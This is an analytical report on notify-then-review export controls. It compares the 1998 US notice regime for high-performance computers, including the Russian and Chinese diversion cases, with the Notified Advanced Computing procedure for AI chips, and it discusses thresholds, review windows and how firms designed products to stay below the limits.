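# How well notify-then-review export controls catch risky technology transfers

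## What a notify-then-review regime is and why governments use one

Export controls are rules by which a state limits what people and companies under its authority may send abroad, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. They cover physical goods, software and know-how, which includes drawings, process recipes and the advice an engineer gives by telephone. A transfer of know-how need not cross a border to be covered. Under American rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States may have made a "deemed export". The Congressional Research Service (2009) listed this doctrine among the disputed parts of the system, along with the controls on encryption, satellites, machine tools and high-performance computers.

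The hard cases are dual-use items, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines as technologies with both commercial and military applications. A fast computer of the 1990s could trace polluted groundwater or simulate an ageing nuclear warhead. Johnson (1997), in *Export Controls*, explained to a House subcommittee that warhead simulation became more valuable when the United States, Russia and about 140 other countries signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions, because a weapons laboratory that is not allowed to test has to rely on calculations. Since the same computer can serve either purpose, officials have to ask who the end user is, meaning the person or body that will finally use it, and the answer is often uncertain. Loose rules may help arm an adversary, while tight rules lose sales, and some critics add that a weaker industry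 is itself a security problem.

A government has several options between leaving a trade alone and forbidding it, and the American computer rules of 1998 used all of them at once. The rules measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A good desktop computer in 1997 reached roughly 200 MTOPS, according to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. The rules also sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 1 was mainly Western Europe and Japan, while Tier 3 held some 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

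| Degree of control | What the exporter does | When officials learn of the transfer | Example from the 1998 computer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free export | Nothing beyond ordinary customs papers | Possibly never | Common desktop computers to most countries |
| Report after the fact | Keeps records and reports sales periodically | Weeks or months afterwards | Machines over 2,000 MTOPS to tier 1 |
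| Notice before the fact | Tells the government and waits | Before shipment | Machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in tier 3 |
| Licence for every transfer | Applies and waits for permission | Before shipment | Machines over 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3, or over 2,000 to military users there |

Beyond the last row lies an embargo, which the United States applied in practice to seven countries, Iran and North Korea among them.

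A notice and a licence application can contain the same information, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing. A sale that needs a licence stays illegal until somebody approves it, so a slow or overworked agency blocks trade. Under a notice rule like the 1998 one, that agency would let the sale through, because it becomes lawful after a fixed number of days unless somebody objects. Governments choose notice rules when they expect most transfers to be harmless but want a chance to catch the few that are not.

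### The sequence, followed through one invented sale

Under the statute behind the 1998 regime, which the U.S. Code preserves in a note, an exporter notifies the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce forwards the notice within 24 hours to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later merged into the State Department. Commerce or any of the other four may object in writing within 10 days (the review window). If any of them objects, the exporter needs a licence, a step the following sections call escalation; otherwise, the export may proceed.

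Suppose a manufacturer in Minnesota agrees to sell a 3,500 MTOPS computer to a weather institute in a tier 3 country. The manufacturer believes the institute is civilian. If it knew of a military or weapons-related use, it would have to apply for a licence instead of filing a notice. Under the implementing rule in the Federal Register (1998), the manufacturer fills in the ordinary licence application form and ticks the box marked "Other", which takes an estimated 52.5 minutes. The clock starts at registration, when Commerce enters the notice in its electronic system, rather than on the day the form arrives. Commerce registers only complete forms.

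Suppose the notice is registered on 2 March 1998. By 3 March the other agencies have it, and they must respond within nine days of referral. They cannot pause the deadline to ask a question or send somebody to look at the institute, although they could with a licence application. On 13 March, the eleventh day after registration, the manufacturer calls an automated status line, hears that nobody has objected, and may ship the machine. It does so under a licence exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item on stated conditions, one of which was the notice. Within 30 days of the export, the manufacturer must send Commerce the end user's name and address, the waybill number and the model or serial numbers. Commerce must then carry out a post-shipment verification, an official visit to check where the machine is and how the institute uses it.

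If the Defense Department instead objects on 9 March, because it has intelligence that a missile design bureau logs on to the institute's computers from another city, the licence exception is no longer available. Commerce gives the notice a new number, treats it as a licence application, and may ask the manufacturer who will have remote access. The application can then be approved (usually with conditions), denied, or "returned without action". Commerce returns an application undecided when the exporter asks for it back or fails to supply missing information within 30 days. The manufacturer may apply again, but the agencies have already determined that this sale needs a licence, so the return in effect blocks the export, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) points out. Agencies escalated 101 of the first 938 notices, and most of those ended as returns, so counting only denials greatly undercounts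 the stopped sales.

A release does not guarantee that a shipment is legal. The manufacturer still breaks the law if it ships after 10 days without an objection, knowing that the institute works for the missile bureau. The duty to seek a licence for a known weapons use is a catch-all control, which depends on the user and the purpose and applies whether or not the agencies noticed anything.

Later regimes have the same basic structure but differ in the details. The item may be an AI chip or, in Japan's scheme, manufacturing know-how. The review window may be longer, and the default rule, which determines what happens if officials don't respond, may require the exporter to wait for an answer.

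### How the first large regime came about

Until 1996 American exporters needed licences for a wide range of fast computers, and Commerce approved 395 such licences in fiscal year 1995. From January 1996 the Clinton administration let companies sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in tier 3 countries without a licence, but sales to military or proliferation-related users there still required one from 2,000 MTOPS upwards. By fiscal year 1997 approvals had fallen to 42. These figures come from *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit body of Congress.

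The administration's case rested largely on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO judged that the study gave no empirical evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed, as its brief required, how countries such as China could use the computers for military purposes. GAO also judged that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, which would mean that American controls could still limit their access.

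The reform moved a difficult judgement from officials to sales departments. Two buyers in the same Chinese city might need different treatment, and it was left to the exporter to tell them apart. Commerce ran seminars and invited companies to telephone when in doubt. It could also issue an inform notice, telling a particular exporter that a particular sale needed a licence, but this helped only if officials heard of the sale beforehand. The government could not publish a full list of suspect buyers, because naming a buyer might reveal the intelligence source. Diamond reported that it had publicly identified two before June 1997, an Israeli university and an Indian electronics company. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge, nevertheless told a Senate subcommittee that companies generally had little trouble working out who the military users were.

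By then three sales were under investigation. In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, had announced that his ministry had acquired American high-performance computers to help maintain its nuclear arsenal. The Russian sales began in the autumn of 1996, although GAO's later summary dates the exports to 1997.

The largest involved Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM's Russian subsidiary, working with two Russian companies, sold it 16 computers in September 1996 and a seventeenth in November, for $2.1 million in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998). The government almost certainly knew about the customer, because IBM had asked Commerce in February 1996 for permission to sell the same laboratory a different model. Commerce turned that request down in mid-October, between the two sales. The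 subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum criminal and civil fines, about $8.7 million. It admitted having had reason to believe that the machines would serve nuclear weapons work, according to a Justice Department release reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). At the time of the plea, Russia was refusing to return the first 16 computers and claimed not to know where the last one was. The fines were four times the value of the sale but did not recover the computers, which is a fair argument for reviewing transfers before they happen.

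Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, sent four machines worth $650,000 to a second weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, also in September 1996. Silicon Graphics (1997) stated that it had understood the machines were for environmental research and had not known the laboratory was a nuclear site. However, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that a guide Commerce published for exporters in 1995 gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". If the company's account is true, self-screening failed even though the government had already published the relevant information.

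In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong firm bought a server from Sun Microsystems, a sale that needed no licence, and resold it to what Reinsch described as a scientific institute near Beijing. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*, American officials later determined that the server had ended up at a military research institute in Changsha. The institute taught missile and rocket technology. Sun settled charges over this and other exports in 2003 for $269,000, and the Hong Kong reseller paid $22,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003).

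Congress first considered returning to licensing. In June 1997 the House voted 332 to 88 to require government approval for every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Supporters argued that companies lacked the intelligence to judge their buyers. The administration and the industry replied, as Odessey reported at the time, that a country refused an American computer would buy one elsewhere, so the bill would only shut American firms out of a growing market. The Senate sided with them on 10 July, voting 72 to 27 (Grams 1997, *DOD Authorization Bill Conference Report*) for a study instead of licences.

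*New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, reports that the two chambers of Congress compromised in conference on notice with a right of objection. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that had originally proposed the licensing rule, got government scrutiny of every sale but not a presumption against selling. President Clinton signed the provision on 18 November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, and the notice procedure took effect the following February.

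The administration disliked even the compromise. Reinsch testified that the new requirements were "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997), and Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned of a bureaucratic logjam. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control replied that Reinsch's own figures implied only about two notices a week. Both sides were guessing at the volume. In the first thirteen and a half months, 938 notices arrived, or about sixteen a week. That was eight times the Wisconsin Project's estimate, but still a modest load for five agencies.

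### What decides whether such a regime works

The three sales that provoked the law also show where a regime of this kind can fail, and they fail it in different places.

Officials can review only the transfers that are reported, and it is doubtful that the Sun server would have been. Hong Kong is not among the tier 3 countries in the Commerce Department list reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *High Performance Computers* (1998), so a sale whose true final destination was Hong Kong needed no notice. The law also covered re-exports, so shipping the server on to the mainland would have required notice, but the duty to give it would have fallen on a reseller in Hong Kong, who had to know the American rule and be willing to follow it.

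Reviewers can recognise a risky transfer more easily when they already know the buyer. A notice that named Chelyabinsk-70 would have been easy to assess, because all the reviewing agencies knew what the laboratory did. A telephone company with undeclared ties to an army is much harder to recognise as a risk, because the agencies need to find intelligence on that particular buyer and act on it within 10 days.

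Escalation does not always stop a risky transfer. IBM's subsidiary delivered its seventeenth computer to Arzamas-16 some weeks after Commerce had rejected the application for the same laboratory. An objection creates a legal barrier backed by penalties, and most large exporters will respect it. But it does not physically stop a shipment or prevent the buyer from approaching another seller who files no notice.

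## Which transfers must be notified

A government has to define which sales must be reported in terms that an exporter can check before shipping, because companies misjudge which sales are risky. The American rules combine three tests, based on how powerful the item is, where it is going and who will use it, and officials see only the sales that meet those tests.

### The 1998 trigger

The 1998 computer rule required a notice for computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS going to any of the 50 tier 3 countries. A seller who knew that the user was military or weapons-related had to apply for a licence instead (Federal Register, 1998). So a 3,500 MTOPS machine for a bank in Cairo needed a notice, while the same machine for the Egyptian army needed a licence. It needed neither if it was for a bank in Lisbon, because Portugal was in tier 1.

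Exporters usually filed a notice rather than applying directly for a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) counts 146 direct licence applications between January 1998 and March 1999, and 938 notices over almost the same period.

The destination test considered more than the buyer's location. Exporters filed eleven notices for Norway, three for Australia and one for Germany, none of which was a country of concern. GAO explains that in such cases the computer was passing through an intermediary in a tier 3 country or going on a ship that would enter tier 3 waters.

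Exporters also had to give notice before shipping parts that they knew would raise an exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Without this rule, a buyer could have imported a 1,900 MTOPS machine freely and ordered extra processors a month later. The rule was weak because it covered only upgrades the exporter knew about, so a dealer who sold processors over the counter and asked no questions had nothing to report. The processors themselves were also lightly controlled. According to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), companies could send processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian users in China and Russia without a licence, and processors of any speed to civilian users in Israel and Saudi Arabia.

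The 1998 law fixed one serious weakness. Under the self-screening of 1996, a company that mistook a weapons laboratory for a civilian institute shipped the machine without the government knowing. After February 1998, the same company had to report the sale because it believed the buyer was civilian, so the agencies could correct an honest mistake about the user. Exporters still judged the machine's speed and destination themselves, but a manufacturer can calculate the speed and usually knows the destination.

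### How the speed limits aged

Congress wrote the notice rule with supercomputers in mind, and the desktop computers of 1997 were far too slow to need a notice. By October 1999, the rule was starting to apply to machines with a single chip. GAO found from manufacturers' figures that two processors on the market exceeded 2,000 MTOPS on their own: AMD's Athlon at 2,130 and Motorola's G4 at 2,469. Motorola expected to have a version rated at 4,630 by the following July.

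In July 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the licence level for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS and the notice level from 2,000 to 6,500. The President could raise the civilian licence level at once, and did so on 3 August. Before raising the notice level, he had to send Congress a report covering foreign availability, the military uses of the computers that would no longer require notice, and the effect of those uses on national security. The change then took effect about 180 days later, on 23 January 2000 (Federal Register, 1999).

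Loosening the controls temporarily widened the range of computers that needed a notice. From August, computers of 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS needed a notice instead of a licence, while those of 2,000 to 6,500 still needed a notice until January. The January change removed the typical sale from review, since the average computer approved for tier 3 between November 1997 and August 1999 rated 3,568 MTOPS. From then on, a military buyer in tier 3 could also receive a machine of up to 6,500 MTOPS with neither a notice nor a licence, provided that its work did not involve missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

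In its report to Congress, the administration conceded that militaries used computers at every level of performance and that no safe limit existed. It justified the new levels, including 6,500 MTOPS, by arguing that computers below them had become too common to control. GAO accepted that computers were getting faster but objected that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". It also found that the report did not address the question about national security and instead discussed the health of the American computer industry.

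Defense and Commerce officials told GAO that they had based the 12,300 MTOPS level on an eight-processor computer with an Intel chip due in mid-2000. Manufacturers estimated that machine's performance at 12,251 MTOPS. Eight-processor machines had only come on sale that summer, and although the Defense Department claimed that companies would produce such systems in the millions, an industry forecast put the number at fewer than 200,000 in 2000. Buyers also had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors, which gave the seller some control over upgrades. On this evidence, the administration was right about the direction of the market but called these machines uncontrollable too early.

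A later increase had the same weakness. IT World Canada reported that GAO found the 32-processor systems used to justify it had not become widely available, and that only one of ten companies surveyed sold one. When changes take months to come into effect, a government has a reason to set levels by forecast, but the forecasts came from an industry that wanted higher levels.

### Why the notices ended

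After 1999 the administration reviewed the levels every six months. For a civilian buyer in tier 3, the range of machines that required a notice changed as follows.

| From | Notice required (MTOPS) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 1998 | 2,000 to 7,000 | Start of the regime |
| 3 August 1999 | 2,000 to 12,300 | Licence level raised |
| 23 January 2000 | 6,500 to 12,300 | Notice level raised after the wait |
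| 14 August 2000 | 12,500 to 20,000 | Both levels raised during the year |
| 13 October 2000 | 12,500 to 28,000 | Licence level raised |
| 19 January 2001 | 12,500 to 85,000 | Licence level raised |
| 26 February 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Notice level raised after the wait |
| 20 March 2001 | None | Notice level raised to the licence level |

The notice regime ended because the notice and licence thresholds both reached 85,000 MTOPS. Notices had applied only to computers between the two thresholds, so there were none left to notify. The Bureau of Export Administration's final rule, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), gives the same reason, explaining that exporters would be applying for a licence above 85,000 MTOPS anyway. Congress did not have to repeal anything. President Clinton's report reached Congress on 19 January 2001 (*2002 Report on Foreign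 Policy Export Controls*, 2002), the day before he left office, and started a waiting period that had by then shrunk to 60 days.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), published in October, had already scheduled the end of the notice requirement by setting the notice and licence levels to meet at 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001. The January rule raised the licence level again, which kept the notice requirement in place for another three weeks. The October rule had also abolished the separate, stricter level for military buyers, on the ground that processors and circuit boards were now good and common enough for buyers to assemble the faster machines themselves.

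Higher limits could not solve the technical problem of clusters, which are powerful systems made by linking many ordinary personal computers. The January rule cited this capability. Three weeks before the announcement, GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) had described clusters that were built from parts anyone could buy and reached about 70,000 MTOPS. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure for deciding which machines to license, because it did not account for clustering or new processor designs.

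Clusters weakened the case for controlling single machines but did not eliminate it. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was much harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software its operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A complete machine from an American manufacturer was therefore still useful to a weapons laboratory. GAO recommended that experts look for a better method of control. The departments of Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing the matter but produced no documents to show it.

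The administration gave the spread of computing power as its reason for the change and offered no finding that the reviews had failed to catch risky buyers. With the notices gone, the rules for machines of up to 85,000 MTOPS were much as they had been in 1996. The catch-all control on known weapons uses still applied, according to *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the later name of the Commerce office that runs export controls. But officials were no longer told of sales in advance. In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with a new formula, adjusted peak performance, described in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

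### The trigger for AI chips

The notice procedure for AI chips, which Commerce calls Notified Advanced Computing, uses the same three tests with different details. It replaces MTOPS with two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Commerce uses it because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the TPP limit.

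Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the year-old first version of the chip limits with two classes. Whether a chip needs a notice depends on its class and on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for use in datacentres. Under the October 2023 limits, these are the combinations for a Chinese buyer.

| Chip | Datacentre product | Other product, such as a gaming card |
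|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Neither |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice | Neither |
| Anything weaker | Neither | Neither |

The notice channel therefore covers both moderately fast datacentre chips and very fast consumer ones. The exporter supplies the TPP, the performance density and a data sheet showing how the manufacturer markets the item. The marketing test spares ordinary gamers a licensing system, but it relies on the manufacturer's own description, and a fast gaming card can do AI work however it is marketed.

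BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in its November 2024 text, requires a notice for shipments of covered items to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also requires one when the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so a shipment to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a notice. The 1998 rule did not consider where a buyer's headquarters or parent was, so a Chinese company's office in a tier 1 country could have bought a computer without a notice. Under the 2024 text, buyers in a further group of countries of concern can receive the same items without a notice, provided that they have no such headquarters or parent.

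As in 1998, an exporter cannot use the notice for a buyer who already needs a licence because of a known weapons or military use. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* adds a new restriction, limiting each notice to one end user and excluding distributors. A company therefore cannot name a wholesaler and leave the final buyer unspecified, but the procedure is awkward for consumer cards, which normally reach their owners through wholesalers and shops. A single notice can cover repeated shipments of the same items to the same user, up to a stated quantity and value. The exporter files it at least 25 days before the first shipment.

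The licensing policy around this trigger has changed considerably. According to Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the worldwide licence requirement for the upper class of chips, except for countries of concern and companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy for China as well. Officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). These datacentre chips still need a licence, so the change did not extend the notice procedure to them.

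The 2026 limits admit two chips by name, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. On AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. This resembles 1999, when officials set the limit at 12,300 for a machine rated at 12,251. Officials may have set limits of this kind to fit products they had already decided to let through, rather than to measure danger.

### Buying and designing below the line

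Buyers and manufacturers can see from any published limit what they can trade without review. Under the computer regime, exporters adjusted individual orders to stay below the limit. GAO found cases in which the agencies had objected to a notice and the exporter then withdrew the resulting licence application and shipped computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. An objection applied to the sale, and under the 1998 rule it did not count as informing the exporter that the buyer was engaged in weapons work. The exporter could therefore legally keep selling slower computers to a customer the agencies had just found suspect.

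How much it matters that a buyer switched to a slower computer depends on what the buyer needed. If a missile bureau needed 5,000 MTOPS in one machine and got 1,900, the control partly succeeded. If the bureau could link several slower machines together, it lost mainly time and convenience. GAO did not count these substitutions, and it could not have counted customers who ordered a slower model from the start, because they do not appear in the records.

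Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to stay under the export limits. The first limits, in October 2022, combined processing performance with the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with slower connections. The 2023 rewrite dropped the connection test and covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered it despite its lower TPP. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. The limits didn't take memory into account, and the H20's memory was fast enough to make it a good chip for running trained AI models.

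The government closed this gap in April 2025 by sending Nvidia an inform notice, which required a licence for exports of the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. That summer the administration agreed to license the chip after all. A later policy lets Chinese customers apply for the H200, which is considerably stronger.

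With the H20, Chinese customers got a much weaker processor than Nvidia's best, which was the purpose of the limit. But the limit applied to each chip, so a customer could order tens of thousands of them without triggering a single notice, much as the buyer of a cluster could in 2000. A manufacturer with a large market at stake will find whatever the formula leaves out. A trigger that also counted the total performance going to one buyer would be harder to design around, although the exporter would have to know what the buyer had bought from others. Some proposals, discussed later, would base reporting thresholds on the computation used in a training run, which is also a total.

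### Sales that nobody reports

The exporter applies all of these tests, and officials normally learn of a sale only if the exporter concludes that the rule covers it. Nine of the 938 notices were returned to the exporter because information was missing or the sale needed a licence from the start, so even firms that knew the procedure sometimes made honest mistakes. A firm that had never heard of the rule would not have filed at all. The headquarters test for chips adds another source of error, because a seller in Texas, for example, has to trace the ownership of a trading company in Malaysia to its ultimate parent, relying mostly on evidence from the buyer.

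Smugglers have reason to conceal the end user, because naming one truthfully in a notice invites an objection. It is easier for them to declare a destination that needs no notice and move the goods on afterwards. Lowering the technical threshold leads companies that already comply to file more notices, but it does little to catch smugglers, because shipments declared for such a destination need no notice at any threshold.

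Governments can rely on someone other than the exporter for some of the tests. Flanagan and colleagues explain that, for the chips that may now go to China under licence, applicants must certify that an independent US laboratory will check the specifications before export. A laboratory can catch a false data sheet, but it cannot determine who owns the buyer. Inform notices have a similar limit. The letter about the H20 worked because Nvidia sold the chip openly and its specifications were widely known. To send such a letter about a hidden buyer, officials would first have to find the buyer without a notification from the exporter.

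## What officials do during the review window

After an exporter files a notice, officials have a fixed number of days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. How much they can find out in that time depends partly on when the count starts, whether anyone can pause it, and what happens if nobody answers.

### The ten days of 1998

Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the ten-day review window began when Commerce received a notice. The implementing rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), instead started the window when Commerce registered the notice. Commerce registered only complete forms, so reviewers did not lose days to collecting missing entries.

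The other agencies had nine days to object, including weekends and holidays. Reviewers had eight working days for a notice registered on Monday 2 March 1998, but only five for one registered on Wednesday 23 December, because Christmas and New Year's Day fell within the period.

The form contained everything in a licence application except the supporting documents, so reviewers could compare the buyer's name, address and stated purpose with what their agencies already knew. In guidance described by GAO, the National Security Council told reviewers to state in any objection whether the sale risked diversion to a military or weapons-related user. Reviewers needed only a reasoned suspicion to object, not proof. State and Commerce disagreed about whether human rights concerns were also sufficient grounds.

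One objection was enough, so the agencies did not vote. The exporter could not argue its case during the ten days. At the Defense Department, only an official at Assistant Secretary level could make the decision under the amended statute, so a desk officer who had doubts had to persuade that official within the same ten days. Congress evidently saw the risk of delay, because it also told the Secretary of Defense to set up procedures that would let the department object in time.

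The confirmation an exporter obtained on the eleventh day meant only that no objection had arrived. Nobody had to approve the sale, and the exporter would have obtained the same confirmation even if no reviewer had opened the notice.

Reviewers could not pause the review period to ask a question. They could object, which turned the notice into a licence application and allowed Commerce to ask for more information. Some of the 101 escalations may therefore have been requests for information. GAO's account is consistent with this, since Commerce typically still needed details after an objection about the end user, anyone with remote access, and the company that would install or service the machine. Objecting over even a small doubt could mean a long delay, because licence approvals for tier 3 countries routinely took more than 90 days, according to Commerce's report on its export controls for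 1998.

### The 25 days for AI chips

BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing exception (NAC) in October 2023 for chips that it considered less dangerous than those needing a licence. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, Albanese (2023) told the White House budget office on behalf of BIS that the notice would let BIS and its partner agencies evaluate the security risk of these chips without burdening exporters unnecessarily. She described NAC as "a prior notification and approval process", whereas the 1998 procedure never involved approval.

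The exporter files the notice through the same online system as a licence application, on nearly the same form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License exceptions* limits each notice to six items, one end user and one ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods), and allows no distributors. BIS returns without action any notice that names more than one end user or consignee, and recommends that exporters list only one chip model. Reviewers therefore assess one customer at a time, and doubts about one buyer do not delay the review of another.

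An exporter can file a notice before it has a firm order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* lets the exporter estimate the quantity and value of future sales in the notice, but requires it to have a written purchase order before each shipment, except for shipments of commercial samples.

BIS has 25 calendar days from registration to tell the exporter that the sale needs a licence. An exporter that has heard nothing checks the status system on the twenty-fifth day and finds either a refusal or a confirmation number. It must enter that number in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic record of shipments. The rule does not cover what happens if the status system shows neither that day, but the exporter would have no number to enter, so in practice it would have to wait.

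A chip that meets the technical limits can still fail the review. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* describes the answers BIS gave to exporters' questions in December 2023. BIS said it would require a licence application for any notice that raised security concerns, whether about the item type, quantity, end user or intended use. For the same reason, it declined to publish a list of eligible chips, although it had heard that one would make the process easier. In a summary on JD Supra, a law firm warned companies not to expect routine release after 25 days.

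BIS said that approval covers only the exporter that filed, and it expected several companies to send notices for the same chip. The separate notices duplicate work, but they also let BIS see what several sellers plan to ship to the same customer, which no single seller knows. Reviewers could add up those orders and object to the total, even though the thresholds apply to each chip separately.

If officials refuse a chip exporter's notice, the exporter must apply for a licence itself. It can also drop the sale, and a count of licence decisions would then miss the refusal. In 1998, Commerce automatically converted a notice that drew an objection into a licence application, so every objection produced a licence case with a recorded outcome.

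### Whether the chip procedure is still in force

The NAC exception survived the rule changes of 2025 and early 2026. In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published that January. The rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made the January 2026 change for chips such as the H200, amended three parts of the export regulations but not the one containing NAC. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions* still lists NAC in a text last revised on 27 February 2026.

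Later evidence supports this. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May, confirmed that companies headquartered in China still need licences for the upper class of chips unless a specified exception is available. NAC is one of those exceptions (Federal Register, 2024). In August 2026, BIS was still telling exporters how to file NAC notices.

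Two changes planned for autumn 2026 could affect NAC. BIS intended to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September, alongside new export measures from the administration's AI plan, which could alter the neighbouring exceptions. Miller Chevalier reports that a suspended rule on affiliates is also due to take effect on 10 November. It would extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to firms they own at least half of. Exporters cannot use NAC for buyers under such restrictions, so they would have to apply for a licence to supply those firms instead of filing a notice.

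There appears to be no published count of NAC notices, releases or refusals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives totals for licence applications, penalties and end-use checks in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, but the main text has no figure for chip notices. BIS should be able to produce a count easily, because it registers each notice and issues a number for each release. The government also created a separate filing code for notified shipments, announced in *New BIS License Types C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024). Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell what share of notices BIS refuses or how much exporters use the procedure.

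### What the design choices do to missed cases and delay

The two procedures differ in most of the details that affect how many risky sales officials miss and how long harmless ones wait.

| Design choice | Computers, 1998 | AI chips, NAC |
|---|---|---|
| Review window | 10 calendar days | 25 calendar days |
| Default rule | Silence authorises the export | Exporter waits for a confirmation number |
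| Who can require a licence | Any of five agencies | BIS, with partner agencies taking part in the review |
| Information | Licence form without supporting documents | Licence form plus chip performance and marketing data |
| What stops the clock | Nothing | Government shutdown, catastrophe or a system failure lasting days |
| After an objection | Commerce converts the notice into a licence application | Exporter must apply for a licence |

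A longer window delays every exporter, including those with harmless customers. Agencies released 828 of the first 938 computer notices, and at ten days each those sales waited 8,280 days in total. With a 25-day window the total would have been 20,700. Exporters lose less time if they file while the factory is still building the machine, and less still under NAC, where one notice can cover many shipments to the same customer. A longer window gives an embassy or another office more time to reply, but the extra 15 days help little if no agency has information on the buyer.

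The default rule determines what happens when an official overlooks a notice. Under the 1998 rule, the sale became lawful anyway and the exporter had no reason to complain, so the mistake could stay hidden. Under NAC, the exporter cannot proceed without a confirmation number, so an overlooked notice delays the sale and the exporter will probably telephone BIS. Requiring confirmation does not protect against an official who issues numbers without reading the notices.

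A lapse in government funding stops the NAC clock, so an exporter whose notice BIS had registered just before the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 could have waited 68 days. Under the wording of the 1998 statute, an exporter who gave notice of a computer export just before such a shutdown could have lawfully shipped the computer after ten days, even though the reviewers were not at work.

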